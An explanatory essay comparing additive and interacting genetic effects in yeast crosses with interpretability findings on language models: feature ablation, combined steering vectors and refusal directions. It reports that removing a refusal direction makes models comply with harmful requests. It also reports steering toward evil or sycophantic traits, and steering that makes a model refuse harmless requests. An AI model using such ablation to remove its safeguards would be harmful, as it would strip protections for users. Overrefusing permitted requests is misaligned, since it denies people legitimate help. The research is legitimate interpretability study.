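Human data are hard to interpret because relatives share homes as well as genes, and because many combinations of variants are too rare to study. Yeast geneticists can avoid both problems by mating two strains and growing thousands of offspring under identical conditions, repeating measurements as often as they want.

### What a cross controls

The offspring in most of these experiments are haploid, meaning they carry one copy of each gene instead of two, so dominance cannot occur. At every locus where the parents differ, each offspring is equally likely to inherit either parent's allele.

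If we code the two alleles as −1 and +1, the interaction between two loci is the product of their codes, which is also −1 in half of the offspring and +1 in the other half. If the loci are on different chromosomes, the product is uncorrelated with either code alone, so the additive term doesn't gain variance from being fitted first. Huang and Mackay showed that it does in natural populations. An interaction is nearly as easy to detect as a single effect of the same strength, because both involve comparing one half of the offspring with the other.

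Crosses can also reveal interactions that look mostly additive when alleles are rare, such as the "exactly one present" rule. Bloom, Ehrenreich and colleagues (2013) therefore cautioned, in *Finding the sources of missing heritability in a yeast cross*, that a cross may overstate how much interactions contribute in a population.

### Additive and pairwise variance in a two-parent cross

Researchers crossed a laboratory yeast strain with a vineyard strain and measured 46 growth traits in 1,008 offspring. They estimated the total genetic contribution from the agreement between repeated measurements of the same strain, subtracted the additive part, and attributed the difference to interactions. The median difference was 30% of the genetic variance, with a range of 2% to 54%. This difference also includes anything else that makes a strain's repeated measurements agree, so it is closer to an upper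 limit than an estimate.

*Genetic interactions contribute less than additive effects to quantitative trait variation* (Bloom, Kotenko and colleagues, 2015) expanded the same cross to 4,390 offspring to measure interactions directly. The researchers determined which parent's allele each offspring carried at about 28,000 sites and measured 20 growth traits at least twice. Each trait was colony size after 48 hours in a particular condition.

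Their method relies on the fact that siblings differ in how much of their genome they share. If two offspring share a fraction A of the genome, they share about A² of all pairs of loci. The expected similarity of their trait values is therefore

covariance = A × additive variance + A² × pairwise interaction variance

Two offspring that share 60% of the genome count as 0.6 on the additive scale and 0.36, the square of 0.6, on the pairwise scale. As sharing increases, additive effects make trait similarity rise in a straight line, while pairwise interactions make it curve upward. The 4,390 offspring form nearly ten million pairs, which is enough to separate the two components. Another term captures any agreement between measurements of the same strain that neither component explains, and the rest is measurement error.

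| Component | Median share of phenotypic variance | Range over 20 traits |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 43.3% | 8.6–70.4% |
| Pairwise interactions | 9.2% | 2.2–21.2% |
| Other repeatable differences between strains | 8.8% | 0.05–21.4% |

The pairwise share was at most half of the additive share for every trait. Interactions among three or more loci could account for some of the last row, but Bloom and colleagues found that three-way interactions were unlikely to explain most of it.

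The pairwise figure may be too high for growth traits in general, because the 20 traits were ones for which the earlier study had found a large gap between total and additive variance. A second bias works in the opposite direction, because the method assumes that the effects of all pairs come from a single bell curve. In simulations, the method made large errors when one very strong interaction dominated the trait, but none of the 20 traits had such an interaction.

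A ratio of nearly five to one does not show that the genes act separately. Suppose a trait equals x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, where each x is 1 if an offspring has a certain allele and 0 otherwise. Each allele has an effect only when another is present, yet additive variance in a cross is 0.80 of the total. In the yeast data, it is about 0.82 of the additive and pairwise total. Bloom and colleagues likewise say their result does not imply that genes fail to interact at the molecular level. The result does show that, among the offspring of these two parents, a weighted sum of alleles predicts growth much better than one might expect from the biology.

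### Searching outward from single effects

With the larger cross, they could also look for individual loci. They had a 90% chance of detecting a locus that explained 0.5% of the variance, or an interaction that explained 0.8%. Interactions have to be larger to be detected because there are many more of them to test. They found 797 loci with additive effects, a median of 42.5 per trait. Together, these loci explained 92% of the additive variance.

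A scan of all pairs of loci found 205 interactions. Both loci had significant effects of their own in 153 of them, only one did in 36, and neither did in 16. At least one locus had a significant effect of its own in 92% of the interactions. The scan tested pairs whether or not either locus had such an effect, so this pattern isn't an artifact of which pairs were tested.

The interactions were also weak. The strongest explained 3.3% of the variance in its trait, compared with 26% for the strongest single locus, and the median interaction explained 0.31%. Most interactions of that size would go undetected even in this cross, and the detected ones accounted for only about 40% of the pairwise variance.

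These results suggest a smaller search, which first finds the loci with single effects and then tests each against the rest of the genome. For a typical trait, this reduces the number of tests from about 400 million to about 1.2 million, so the significance threshold can be less strict. The smaller search found 266 interactions, including 172 of the 205 from the full scan.

Bloom and colleagues estimated that interactions between significant loci and all other sites in the genome explained 9.4% of the variance, about the same as interactions among all possible pairs. Interactions among the significant loci alone explained only 4.5%. A researcher who tested only combinations of factors already known to matter would therefore have missed about half of the interaction variance.

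Nguyen Ba, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Barcoded bulk QTL mapping reveals highly polygenic and epistatic architecture*, still took the narrower approach of starting from loci with single effects, but they used 100,000 offspring of the same two strains. They found more than 100 loci for almost every one of 18 traits, which gave them many more partners to test, and they detected hundreds of interactions for most traits. They argue that this approach misses little, because an interaction usually gives each of its loci some average effect. This is true unless the average effects cancel. In a cross, they cancel exactly under the "exactly one present" rule, so such a search is most likely to miss a strong interaction of this kind in a cross. The 16 pairs without single effects suggest that such cases exist but are uncommon.

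Geneticists disagree about whether the most connected loci are easy to find in this way. *Dynamic genetic architecture of yeast response to environmental perturbation* reports that hubs, the loci that interact with many others, often have little or no effect of their own. *The interplay of additivity, dominance, and epistasis on fitness*, a study of a diploid cross, instead found a modest number of hubs with large effects. Other loci often changed these effects or masked them completely.

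The model in the 100,000-offspring study explained only marginally more variance when it included interactions. Nguyen Ba and colleagues also put one or two vineyard variants into the laboratory strain and measured how the engineered strains grew. The additive model systematically overestimated the effects of these changes. Including pairwise interactions reduced the error, but the predictions were still only modestly accurate. The additive model's estimates were averages over all the offspring, whereas the engineered strains had one genetic background. Interactions can therefore matter for predicting the effect of an intervention even when they barely improve prediction across a population.

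### Where the additive model fails

In *Accounting for genetic interactions improves modeling of individual quantitative trait phenotypes*, Forsberg, Bloom and colleagues (2017) reanalyzed the 4,390 offspring to see which individuals the additive model predicts poorly. They chose 15 networks, each with a hub locus and five loci that interact with it. Six loci with two alleles each give 64 combinations, so each combination had about 70 offspring, enough to measure its average growth directly.

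Additive models of these networks explained 28% of the phenotypic variance on average, and interaction terms added only about 5 percentage points. Yet in 14 of the 15 networks, the additive predictions were significantly biased for at least one combination. In one network, they were biased for 23 of the 64 combinations. The errors were largest for the combinations with the best or worst growth. For growth on indoleacetic acid, the prediction for the most extreme combination was off by 1.7 standard deviations. Adding pairwise terms removed all detectable bias in the predictions for most networks.

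The hub in the indoleacetic acid network works somewhat like a switch. Offspring with the vineyard allele at the hub grow about equally well whatever alleles they have at the other five loci, but those loci strongly affect growth in offspring with the laboratory allele. The network's additive effects account for 3% of the variance in growth among offspring with the vineyard allele and 36% among those with the laboratory allele.

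Forsberg and colleagues then used the 64 measured averages to simulate populations with other allele frequencies. The genes acted the same way in every simulation, but the additive variance due to the hub ranged from 0 to 58% of the total variance, depending only on the allele frequencies at the other five loci.

### An eight-parent cross

*Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits* (Cromie, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports results that look much less additive. The researchers crossed eight strains from around the world over three rounds of mating and measured the growth of 9,344 haploid offspring in ten conditions. At 72 hours, genetic differences explained 95% to 99% of the variance, but additive effects explained only 38% on ordinary rich medium to 76% with added cadmium.

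The results differ from those of the two-parent cross partly because the shares are fractions of different totals. Cromie and colleagues calculated the eight-parent shares from averages of repeated measurements, which removes most of the measurement error. In the 2015 two-parent study, error made up more than a third of the variance. If that error were excluded, additive effects would account for roughly 69% of the remaining variance, pairwise interactions for 15% and other strain differences for 16%. The additive share would then be within the range for the eight-parent cross, though well above its lower end.

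Interactions may explain only part of the gap between 38% and 95% or more. Cromie and colleagues say that the gap in several conditions suggests a role for interactions, but they do not estimate what share of it interactions explain. They found that pairwise interactions were common but weak. They took the strongest interaction between each pair of chromosomes in each condition, and 57% of these 1,200 interactions were significant. The median one explained 1.5% of the variance. Only the cadmium and galactose conditions had any above 5%, and the maximum was 16.5%. Allowing the loci in their additive models to interact hardly improved predictions for held-out strains.

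Most of the gap is therefore unexplained. It may include many interactions too weak to detect, interactions among three or more loci, and experimental differences that happen to be consistent for a strain. Some of it could be additive, because Cromie and colleagues estimated the additive share by reducing the eight parental versions of each locus to two alleles. At 36 of the 349 loci they mapped, the parental versions had more than two distinct levels of effect, which two alleles cannot fully represent.

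The eight-parent design reveals interactions that a two-parent cross cannot contain. The most important locus for growth on the sugar galactose is *GAL3*, a gene that turns on the genes for digesting galactose. Two of the eight parents have broken versions of *GAL3*, and the locus explains 42% of the variance. A third parent has versions of three digestive genes, *GAL1*, *GAL7* and *GAL10*, that came from another yeast species. In offspring with these foreign genes, a broken *GAL3* makes no difference, probably because the foreign genes no longer need *GAL3* to turn them on.

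The foreign genes had only a very weak effect on their own, so a test limited to pairs of strong loci would have missed the interaction. Cromie and colleagues found it by testing *GAL3* against the whole genome, which is the kind of search that the 2015 results support.

These loci divide the offspring into three groups in which different genes affect growth. The table compares an additive model fitted to the whole population with additive models fitted to each group separately. Each figure is the change in unexplained variance compared with predicting the group's average.

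| Group | Share of strains | Whole-population model | Group's own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working *GAL3*, no foreign genes | 69% | −31% | −32% |
| Broken *GAL3*, no foreign genes | 22% | −6% | −27% |
| Foreign genes | 9% | +28% | −40% |

In the smallest group, the whole-population model does worse than predicting the same value for every member. An additive model with different weights still predicts growth in this group quite well. Because the group is small, the whole-population model's errors there have little effect on its overall fit.

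### How the choice of parents and traits moves the estimate

The two original strains do not seem unusual. Bloom, Boocock and colleagues (2019) crossed 16 diverse strains, each with two of the others, and measured 38 traits in 13,950 offspring (*Rare variants contribute disproportionately to quantitative trait variation in yeast*). On average, additive effects explained just over half of the phenotypic variance and pairwise interactions explained 8%. Their model included separate terms for interactions involving known loci, to avoid underestimating interaction variance when a few interactions are large.

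But each offspring still had only two parents. The 16 strains included one with a broken *GAL3* and the one with the foreign galactose genes, and no cross combined them. More crosses of this kind would sample more alleles, but not necessarily the combinations that interact.

Results are similar in diploid yeast, which have two copies of each gene, as humans do. *Powerful decomposition of complex traits in a diploid model* puts the additive component at 73%, dominance at 10%, pairwise interactions at 7% and three-way interactions at 1.7%, based on 6,642 strains in many environments. The small three-way component is some evidence against three-way interactions as the main explanation for the gap in the eight-parent cross, although the parents and traits were different.

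The choice of trait has a larger effect. In the 2013 study, a single interaction explained 14% of the genetic variance in growth on the sugar maltose, and 71% of the gap between total and additive variance. For most other traits, the detected interactions explained little. All of these studies measured growth, which depends on many cellular processes. Taylor and Ehrenreich (2014), in *Genetic Interactions Involving Five or More Genes Contribute to a Complex Trait*, instead studied an unusual colony shape that appeared in some offspring of a yeast cross. They found that five loci together produce the shape, and identified a gene at each locus whose deletion made it disappear.

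If a trait appears only in offspring with the right allele at all five loci, one offspring in 32 will have it. Single-locus terms then explain 5/31 of the variance, or 16%, and pairwise terms another 32%. The remaining 52% comes from combinations of three or more loci.

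## Dictionary features: how well single effects predict joint effects

Researchers can subtract any of a feature dictionary's directions from a language model's activation, run the rest of the model and see how the output changes. By doing this for single features and for many combinations, they can learn whether the single effects predict the joint effects.

### A cross made of features

Ma and colleagues keep each dictionary feature with probability one half, the same chance that a haploid yeast offspring inherits a given parent's variant. Each combination of kept features corresponds to an offspring, and a score for the model's behavior corresponds to that offspring's trait. One parent corresponds to the original activation, with all the chosen features present, and the other to the same activation with all of them removed.

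*A Mereological Approach to Higher-Order Structure in Complex Systems* (2024) defines epistasis as a sum of trait values over all combinations of the variants, with alternating signs. For two variants, the sum has four terms. Ma and colleagues use the same sum to define interactions between features, and average it over the states of all the other features.

A model is in some ways easier to study than yeast. An experimenter can remove any two of a model's features independently, whereas neighboring yeast genes tend to be inherited together. The model also gives the same score whenever it receives the same activation, while measurements of yeast colonies vary even within a strain.

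But genes are discrete natural units, not weighted mixtures of one another. A dictionary feature is a direction learned by a separate network, and another network might have learned different ones. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that dictionaries trained from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. Features within a single dictionary can also be hard to tell apart. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reports this difficulty for features with similar themes in a dictionary for Llama 3.1.

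An additive share measured this way also depends on which features the researchers chose to remove and how often, because their removals produce all the variance in the experiment. Yeast strains naturally carry different alleles, but a model given the same prompt always has the same features at the same strengths, so there is no natural population of variants.

### The additivity residual

For each prompt, Ma and colleagues take the activation at one layer and one token and find the 16 most active features. They then subtract the contributions of a random subset of these features. They leave the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct, so removing no features gives exactly the original activation. Of the 65,536 possible subsets, they sample 384, fit their models on 256 and test the predictions on the other 128.

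The score is usually the difference between the model's internal scores for two possible next words, such as the correct and incorrect forms of a verb. This difference is the log-odds of one word against the other, so the final conversion into probabilities cannot create an interaction.

Their measure, the additivity residual, is the fraction of the variance that the best additive model leaves unexplained, or one minus the additive share.

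Their theorem shows that this leftover variance consists entirely of interactions. The researchers keep or remove each feature independently, so the variance splits into separate parts for single features, pairs, triples and so on. The best additive model captures only the single-feature parts.

When each feature is present with probability one half, a single feature adds a quarter of its squared average effect to the variance of the score, and a pair adds only a sixteenth of its squared average interaction. Interactions therefore account for less of the variance than their size might suggest. For example, if the score is 0 with neither of two features, 2 with A alone, 3 with B alone and 4 with both, then A adds 2 when B is absent and only 1 when B is present. The average effects are 1.5 for A and 2.5 for B, which contribute variances of 0.56 and 1.56, and the interaction of −1 contributes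 0.06. The residual, which is the interaction's share of the total variance, is 0.03 even though B halves the effect of A.

A second theorem concerns ranking. If an additive model puts two subsets in the wrong order, its error in predicting the difference between their scores is at least as large as the true difference. A small residual therefore limits how often the best additive model reverses subsets whose scores are far apart, but the model may still reverse subsets with nearly equal scores.

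In practice, researchers can only estimate the residual from a sample of subsets, and the estimate includes fitting error. When Ma and colleagues drew fresh samples for the same prompts, the residuals typically varied by about 14%, but the quality of the predicted rankings varied by less than 1%.

### Results on ordinary language tasks

The main experiments covered Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B on six tasks: copying a repeated name, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a pronoun in a biography, recalling a fact, working out which of two people receives something, and comparing numbers. Extra layers and smaller models brought the total to 57 settings.

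The residual was positive in every case. This is unsurprising, since a network with many nonlinear steps is unlikely to be perfectly additive. When the researchers replaced the behavior score with a weighted sum of the activation's entries, the residual was zero to within rounding error, so the method does not produce false interactions.

At the main layer studied in each model, the median residual ranged from 0.015 to 0.082 across the 18 combinations of model and task, so additive models explained roughly 92% to 98% of the variance. These effects were closer to additive than the genetic effects on growth in the two-parent yeast cross.

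These layers are about two thirds to three quarters of the way through each model. This favors additivity, because fewer nonlinear steps remain after the removal. Ma and colleagues compared early and late layers for three tasks in each model, and the residual was lower at the late layer in eight of the nine cases. For copying in Mistral, it fell from 0.18 at layer 8 to 0.02 at layer 24. The exception was copying in Llama, where it rose from 0.20 to 0.26.

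The residual also depends on how much of each feature is removed. In eight of nine cases, it fell when the researchers subtracted only half of each feature's contribution, which is consistent with most smooth functions being nearly straight over a short enough distance. Including more features raised the residual. For comparing numbers in a smaller Gemma model, it was 0.046 with six features and 0.087 with twenty.

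They then added a term for each of the 120 pairs of features. This raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores in all 18 combinations, from an average of 0.978 to 0.996. A model with 120 randomly chosen three-way terms in place of the pairs did worse in all 18, so the improvement did not come just from having more coefficients.

For many purposes, 0.978 is already good enough. Using the additive model to pick the highest-scoring subset would lose an average of 2.7% of the range between the best and worst subsets, compared with 0.5% for the pairwise model. The additive model is less reliable at predicting whether a removal will raise or lower the score. It got the direction wrong for 5% to 13% of the held-out subsets, depending on the model and task, compared with 2% to 11% with pairwise terms. Those errors matter to someone who removes features to suppress a dangerous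 behavior.

Additivity also depends on what kind of part researchers remove. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied eleven attention heads, components that move information between tokens, in a small version of GPT-2. The model uses these heads to identify which of two people receives something, and some are backups that take over when the main ones are missing. Removing each head separately lowered the score by amounts that summed to 0.67, but removing all eleven together lowered it by 1.30. The separate effects were smaller because removing one redundant part has little effect while the others can compensate. For a random set of eleven heads, the effects were roughly additive.

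In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026), by contrast, an additive model of three groups of heads explained 57.2% of the variance, and adding every possible interaction between the groups raised this only to 57.8%. The remaining 42% must come from something else, presumably differences between prompts. A poor additive fit is evidence of interaction only if a model with interactions fits better. Ma and colleagues fit a separate model for each prompt, so differences between prompts don't worsen their fit.

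### Dependence on the choice of features

The same computation can look interactive or additive depending on how one describes the activation. Suppose that two features have strengths x₁ and x₂ and that the output is x₁ × x₂. Removing either feature brings the output to zero, so their effects do not add. Now describe the same activation by u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂. Since

x₁x₂ = (u² − v²) / 4

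the output is a term that depends only on u plus a term that depends only on v. Removing u and removing v have effects that add exactly, though nothing about the model has changed.

To test how much this matters, Ma and colleagues randomly rotated the 16 contributions for each prompt. The rotated pieces have the same sum as the originals and span the same part of activation space, but each one mixes several features. The table shows median residuals for six of the 18 comparisons.

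| Model and task | Dictionary features | Random rotations |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, subject-verb agreement | 0.022 | 0.120 |
| Llama, comparing numbers | 0.063 | 0.178 |
| Llama, copying | 0.059 | 0.166 |
| Gemma, factual recall | 0.056 | 0.094 |
| Gemma, who receives something | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| Mistral, comparing numbers | 0.065 | 0.066 |

Dictionary features had the lower residual in all 18 comparisons, although the last two rows are nearly ties. Sparse autoencoders are trained only to reconstruct activations from a few directions, not to find directions whose effects on behavior add. The result is therefore some evidence that dictionaries find divisions that exist in the model's own computation.

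Random rotations are a fairly weak baseline, however. They keep the average squared size of the change to the activation the same, so larger changes do not explain the gap. But removing a rotated piece can leave some of the original features with negative strength or with more strength than they started with. The model may respond less additively to such unnatural states, however good the dictionary is. A harder test would search for the coordinates that minimize the residual and check whether they resemble the dictionary.

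Reconstruction error, the standard measure of a dictionary's quality, is not a quick way to tell whether its features are additive. Ma and colleagues compared six dictionaries at the same point in Gemma-3 1B. A higher residual was correlated with more errors about the direction of an effect (0.27 to 0.43 across three tasks). Reconstruction error had almost no correlation with these direction errors (−0.11 to −0.01).

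### Dictionaries with interaction terms

An ordinary dictionary has trouble with concepts whose meaning is not just the meanings of their parts added together. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Starbucks. The dictionary can give the company its own direction, which hides any connection to stars and coffee. Or it can add a "star" direction to a "coffee" direction, but then it represents the company the same way as any text that mentions both.

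PolySAE is a sparse autoencoder that rebuilds the activation with products of features as well as single features:

activation ≈ b + Σ aᵢzᵢ + λ₂ Σ bᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + λ₃ (terms for triples)

The z's are the feature strengths, the vectors b, aᵢ and bᵢⱼ are learned, and the λ's control how much the products contribute. When "star" and "coffee" are both active, their product can add a vector that neither contributes alone. The network computes each feature's strength from a weighted sum of the activation's entries, as in an ordinary sparse autoencoder, so only the rebuilding step changes.

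With 16,384 features, there are about 134 million pairs, far too many to learn an independent vector for each. PolySAE instead compresses the features into a few dozen numbers and squares or cubes each one, which generates products of features. It then maps the results back to activation space. For the small GPT-2, this increases the number of parameters by about 3%.

Koromilas and colleagues compared ordinary and polynomial dictionaries in four models with up to 2 billion parameters, using three types of sparse autoencoder. Both kinds of dictionary reconstructed activations with similar error. The researchers then classified texts by topic, language or sentiment, using one feature at a time. Polynomial features scored about 8 points higher on average on F1, a 100-point measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The gains were around 12 points in GPT-2 but only 3 in Gemma-2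 2B. With five features instead of one, the average advantage fell to 5 to 6 points, which suggests that ordinary dictionaries often hold the same information but spread it over more features.

The strength of a learned interaction had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the two features occurred together, so the interactions do not simply reflect co-occurrence. A language model judged 70,000 of the pairs and gave 12% a score above 0.9 for matching the concept that the two features would be expected to form.

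The PolySAE paper also steers GPT-2 by adding the directions for two features. Adding PolySAE's directions for "Canada" and "oil" led the model to name the Keystone XL pipeline, while the ordinary dictionary's directions led it to name a different pipeline. PolySAE did better for 21 of 27 such concepts. The paper reports this as steering with interaction directions, but the added vector was the sum of the two single-feature directions, without the product term. The experiment therefore shows that PolySAE learns better single directions for this purpose, but it doesn't test how the interaction terms affect behavior.

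PolySAE's product terms also concern a different part of the computation from the additivity residual: they describe combinations that earlier layers have already formed, while the residual measures how later layers respond. A dictionary could need many product terms to rebuild an activation whose later effects are perfectly additive, or few to rebuild one whose later effects are far from additive.

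### Combining steering directions

Removing features that are already present is an easy test of whether single effects predict joint effects. Steering often adds directions more strongly than the model would have used them, and Ma and colleagues found that the effects of added directions combined much less predictably.

Ma and colleagues took 16 directions from *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025), a method that picks the dictionary features most correlated with success on a task and adds their directions as the model generates text. Each direction belonged to a different layer of Llama-3.1 8B, between layers 12 and 30. They tested 1,024 combinations and scored each by its accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark.

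| | Additive model | Pairwise model |
|---|---|---|
| Variance unexplained on held-out combinations | 64% | 39% |
| Rank correlation | 0.59 | 0.78 |

Some of the 39% is fitting error. The pairwise model estimates 137 coefficients from 512 combinations, and by the usual least-squares formula, this error could account for about a quarter of the 39%. Results also varied widely between subjects. The additive model left 22% of the variance unexplained in engineering and 92% in chemistry, and pairwise terms made the predictions worse in five of the 14 subjects, which had only 100 questions each.

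At least three differences between the experiments could explain why additivity broke down. One is that the removal experiment measured internal scores rather than accuracy, which depends on which answer scores highest. If the correct answer trails by 1.5 and two directions each raise its score by 1, neither direction alone changes the model's choice, but both together do. The effects then interact strongly in accuracy even though they add perfectly in internal scores.

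The experiments also differ in where the changes enter the model. In the removal experiment, all 16 removals changed the same activation. In the steering experiment, the effect of a direction added at layer 12 passed through many nonlinear steps before reaching layer 30, where another direction was added. It also altered the activations that all the later directions were added to.

The third is the size and direction of the change. Cho and colleagues varied the steering strength for a set of features meant to make Gemma-2 2B refuse harmful requests. The refusal rate was 46% without steering and 60% at the standard strength. If effects added, doubling the strength would give about 74%. The actual rate was 7.5%, because the model's output had broken down. Combining many directions can likewise push an activation past the range in which the model works. Ronge and colleagues also found that steering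 in Llama 3.1 is sensitive to strength, layer and context.

Ma and colleagues did not vary these factors separately, so their relative importance is unknown. The number of directions clearly matters, though. In a smaller version of the experiment, the additive model left 26% of the variance unexplained with six directions and 78% with all sixteen. (The larger experiment's figure of 64% for the same sixteen shows how uncertain these estimates are.)

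### Interference between trait vectors

Other researchers have combined steering vectors for personality traits or styles, with mixed results. In one example from *PERSONA* (2026), the effects added almost perfectly. A vector for inventiveness raised a carelessness score by 0.7 from a baseline of 2.8, and a vector for nervousness raised it by 7.7. Applying both gave 11.2, which equals the baseline plus the two increases. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), however, traits became weaker as the researchers combined more vectors, and with four vectors most methods no longer produced the intended traits.

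The angle between two vectors partly explains how well their effects combine. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) found that adding two vectors works well when they are nearly perpendicular and becomes less reliable as they grow more similar. *ORBIT* (2026) found that vectors for a concise tone and an expert tone partly oppose each other, with a cosine of −0.45, while those for casual and empathetic tones overlap, with a cosine of 0.46. Adding such vectors can cancel some traits and exaggerate others. A vector much longer than the rest can also dominate the sum.

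But cancellation is not an interaction in the statistical sense. Suppose the concise vector alone lowers the expertise score by 25 points and the expert vector alone lowers the conciseness score by 25. An additive model then predicts that adding both vectors will leave each trait 25 points weaker than steering for it alone. To show an interaction, researchers have to measure each vector's effect on the other trait and find that the joint result differs from the sum of the separate effects.

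This complicates the closest available evidence on harmful traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested all 171 pairs of 19 traits in Qwen3-8B, including evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The study added the steering vectors for both traits at the same layer and at the highest strength it used, and another language model rated each trait from 0 to 100. Both traits remained strong in 64 pairs, one dominated in 67, and both fell by more than 20 points from their levels when steered alone in 40.

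All 40 of these collapses occurred when neither trait was part of the model's default behavior. Zeng and colleagues conclude that default traits act as anchors. However, their categories don't separate interaction from additive cancellation, and two vectors at full strength may simply be too large a change. Their results show that combining such vectors doesn't reliably produce both traits, but they don't establish why.

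### What is missing for harmful behavior

The small residuals in the removal experiment come from copying, grammar, factual recall and simple comparisons, and the large one for steering comes from exam questions. None of these tasks involves harmful behavior. No comparable measurement seems to exist for refusal or deception, and there is little reason to assume that the figures would be similar. A verb's form usually depends only on the number of its subject, while a decision to refuse may depend on the topic, the apparent purpose and the instructions the model has received.

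The available results on refusal are suggestive at best. Cho and colleagues found that steering Gemma-2 2B with its single best feature left the refusal rate on harmful requests at 46.6%, while steering with one feature from each layer raised it to 73.8%. They did not report what each of the other features does alone, so the features might work only in combination, or the increase could equally be the sum of 25 or so small effects. The test set was also small, with 108 requests.

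Prakash and colleagues give stronger evidence of interaction. They find that some features involved in refusal become active only when others are removed, so the features' separate effects cannot sum to their joint effect. This resembles the backup heads in GPT-2.

The choice of features matters here too, because what looks like one cause in one description of the activation can be hundreds in another. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) reports that it took hundreds of dictionary features to span most of a single direction associated with refusal in Gemma-2 9B. When matched for their effect on refusal, interventions on the features and on the direction gave statistically indistinguishable rates of unsafe output.

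## Refusal: one direction or several that depend on each other

The case for a single additive feature looks stronger for refusal than for any other safety behavior, though nobody seems to have measured refusal's additive share. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found one direction in each that largely controls refusal. Adding this direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, with little change to their other abilities.

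### What a difference of means contains

The method behind this result is simple:

direction = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

Arditi and colleagues used 128 requests of each kind. Averaging cancels most of what varies within a set, such as the topic of each request, and keeps whatever differs between the sets. They computed the difference between the two averages at every layer and at several tokens after the request, then kept the vector that controlled refusal best with the fewest side effects. This procedure can show that a direction that controls refusal exists, but it doesn't search for others.

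The vector can also contain more than one feature. Suppose harmful requests score on average 3 units higher than harmless ones on a "harm" feature and 2 units higher on an "about to refuse" feature. The difference of means is then three times the harm direction plus twice the refusal direction, so adding it changes both features at once.

Even a direction that contains a single feature may have many causes. A fire alarm can have sensors on every floor and only one bell. Someone who controls the bell controls the alarm completely, but can't tell from this how many sensors there are or whether two must trip before the bell rings. Likewise, a combination computed by earlier layers looks like any other direction by the time an experimenter adds or removes it, as with disc ownership in OthelloGPT.

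### Many kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are harmless but incomplete, or that ask for something they can't do. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 types of refusal. The cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular. Yet adding any one of the 11 made Gemma-2 9B refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 92% of the harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model worded its refusals. With one direction it stressed that it is not human, while with others it made moral judgments or briefly expressed confusion.

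Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions all act as one control knob. However, differences between them are hard to see when a model refuses nearly everything. The direction for incomplete requests was also an exception, with almost no effect on Qwen-7B. When steered with it, the model refused 50% of the requests it should refuse and 47% of the harmless ones, compared with 50% of each without steering. And when the researchers removed the direction for safety refusals, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. Using a feature dictionary, they found a small core of features common to all the types of refusal, plus many that appeared in only one or a few. On this account, which is additive, each direction is a different weighted sum of overlapping features.

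In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals due to missing knowledge with refusals for safety more carefully. They wrote 213 groups of four matched questions. A group might include a request for the phone number of a fictional person, which the model can't know, and one for the number of a real person, which it shouldn't give. The other two questions had similar wording but deserved an answer. In six models, the directions for the two types of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where it was highest.

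Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along a common direction midway between them. This adds no evidence beyond the cosine between the two directions, because two unit vectors with a cosine of c each have a component of √((1 + c)/2) along the line midway between them. That component is 0.92 for c = 0.7, and it would be 0.71 even for perpendicular vectors. The probe results are more informative, and they show that the two types of refusal share something but are not interchangeable. A probe trained on safety refusals correctly classified about 80% to 86% of the knowledge questions, but one trained on knowledge refusals correctly classified only about 58% to 63% of the safety questions, where guessing gives 50%.

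The best evidence for a shared channel comes from *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026), which traces how refusal vectors affect the rest of the model. The vectors came from three different methods and had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42 with each other. Random directions in a space with a few thousand dimensions have cosines of around 0.02, so these vectors are related, but not closely. About a tenth of the connections after the point of steering were enough to reproduce 85% of a vector's effect. These connections overlapped by about 90% between vectors, and those found for one vector also reproduced the effects of the others. Random sets of connections twice as large reproduced less than 10% of the effect.

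Cheng and colleagues traced the effects of vectors they had added, so an ordinary refusal might also involve other pathways. Their results and those of Joad and colleagues show that several directions can lead to the same output. Because the researchers added each direction separately, the results provide little evidence about whether the directions interact.

### Cones and the test of independence

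Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenged the single-direction account more directly. Instead of averaging activations, they used an optimization procedure to search for directions that control refusal while leaving responses to harmless requests unchanged. They found whole cones of them. A cone is the set of all vectors of the form

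λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero

where the b's are perpendicular to one another. Every model they tested had refusal cones of up to five dimensions, though the directions in the larger cones were less reliable. Bigger models seemed to support cones with more dimensions.

A cone is evidence that several directions affect refusal, but not that they interact or even that they reflect several mechanisms. Suppose a model refuses when x₁ + x₂ exceeds a threshold, where x₁ and x₂ are the activation's components along two perpendicular directions. Raising either component, or both in any proportion, makes refusal more likely. The positive combinations of the two directions therefore form a two-dimensional cone, although the model computes a single additive score.

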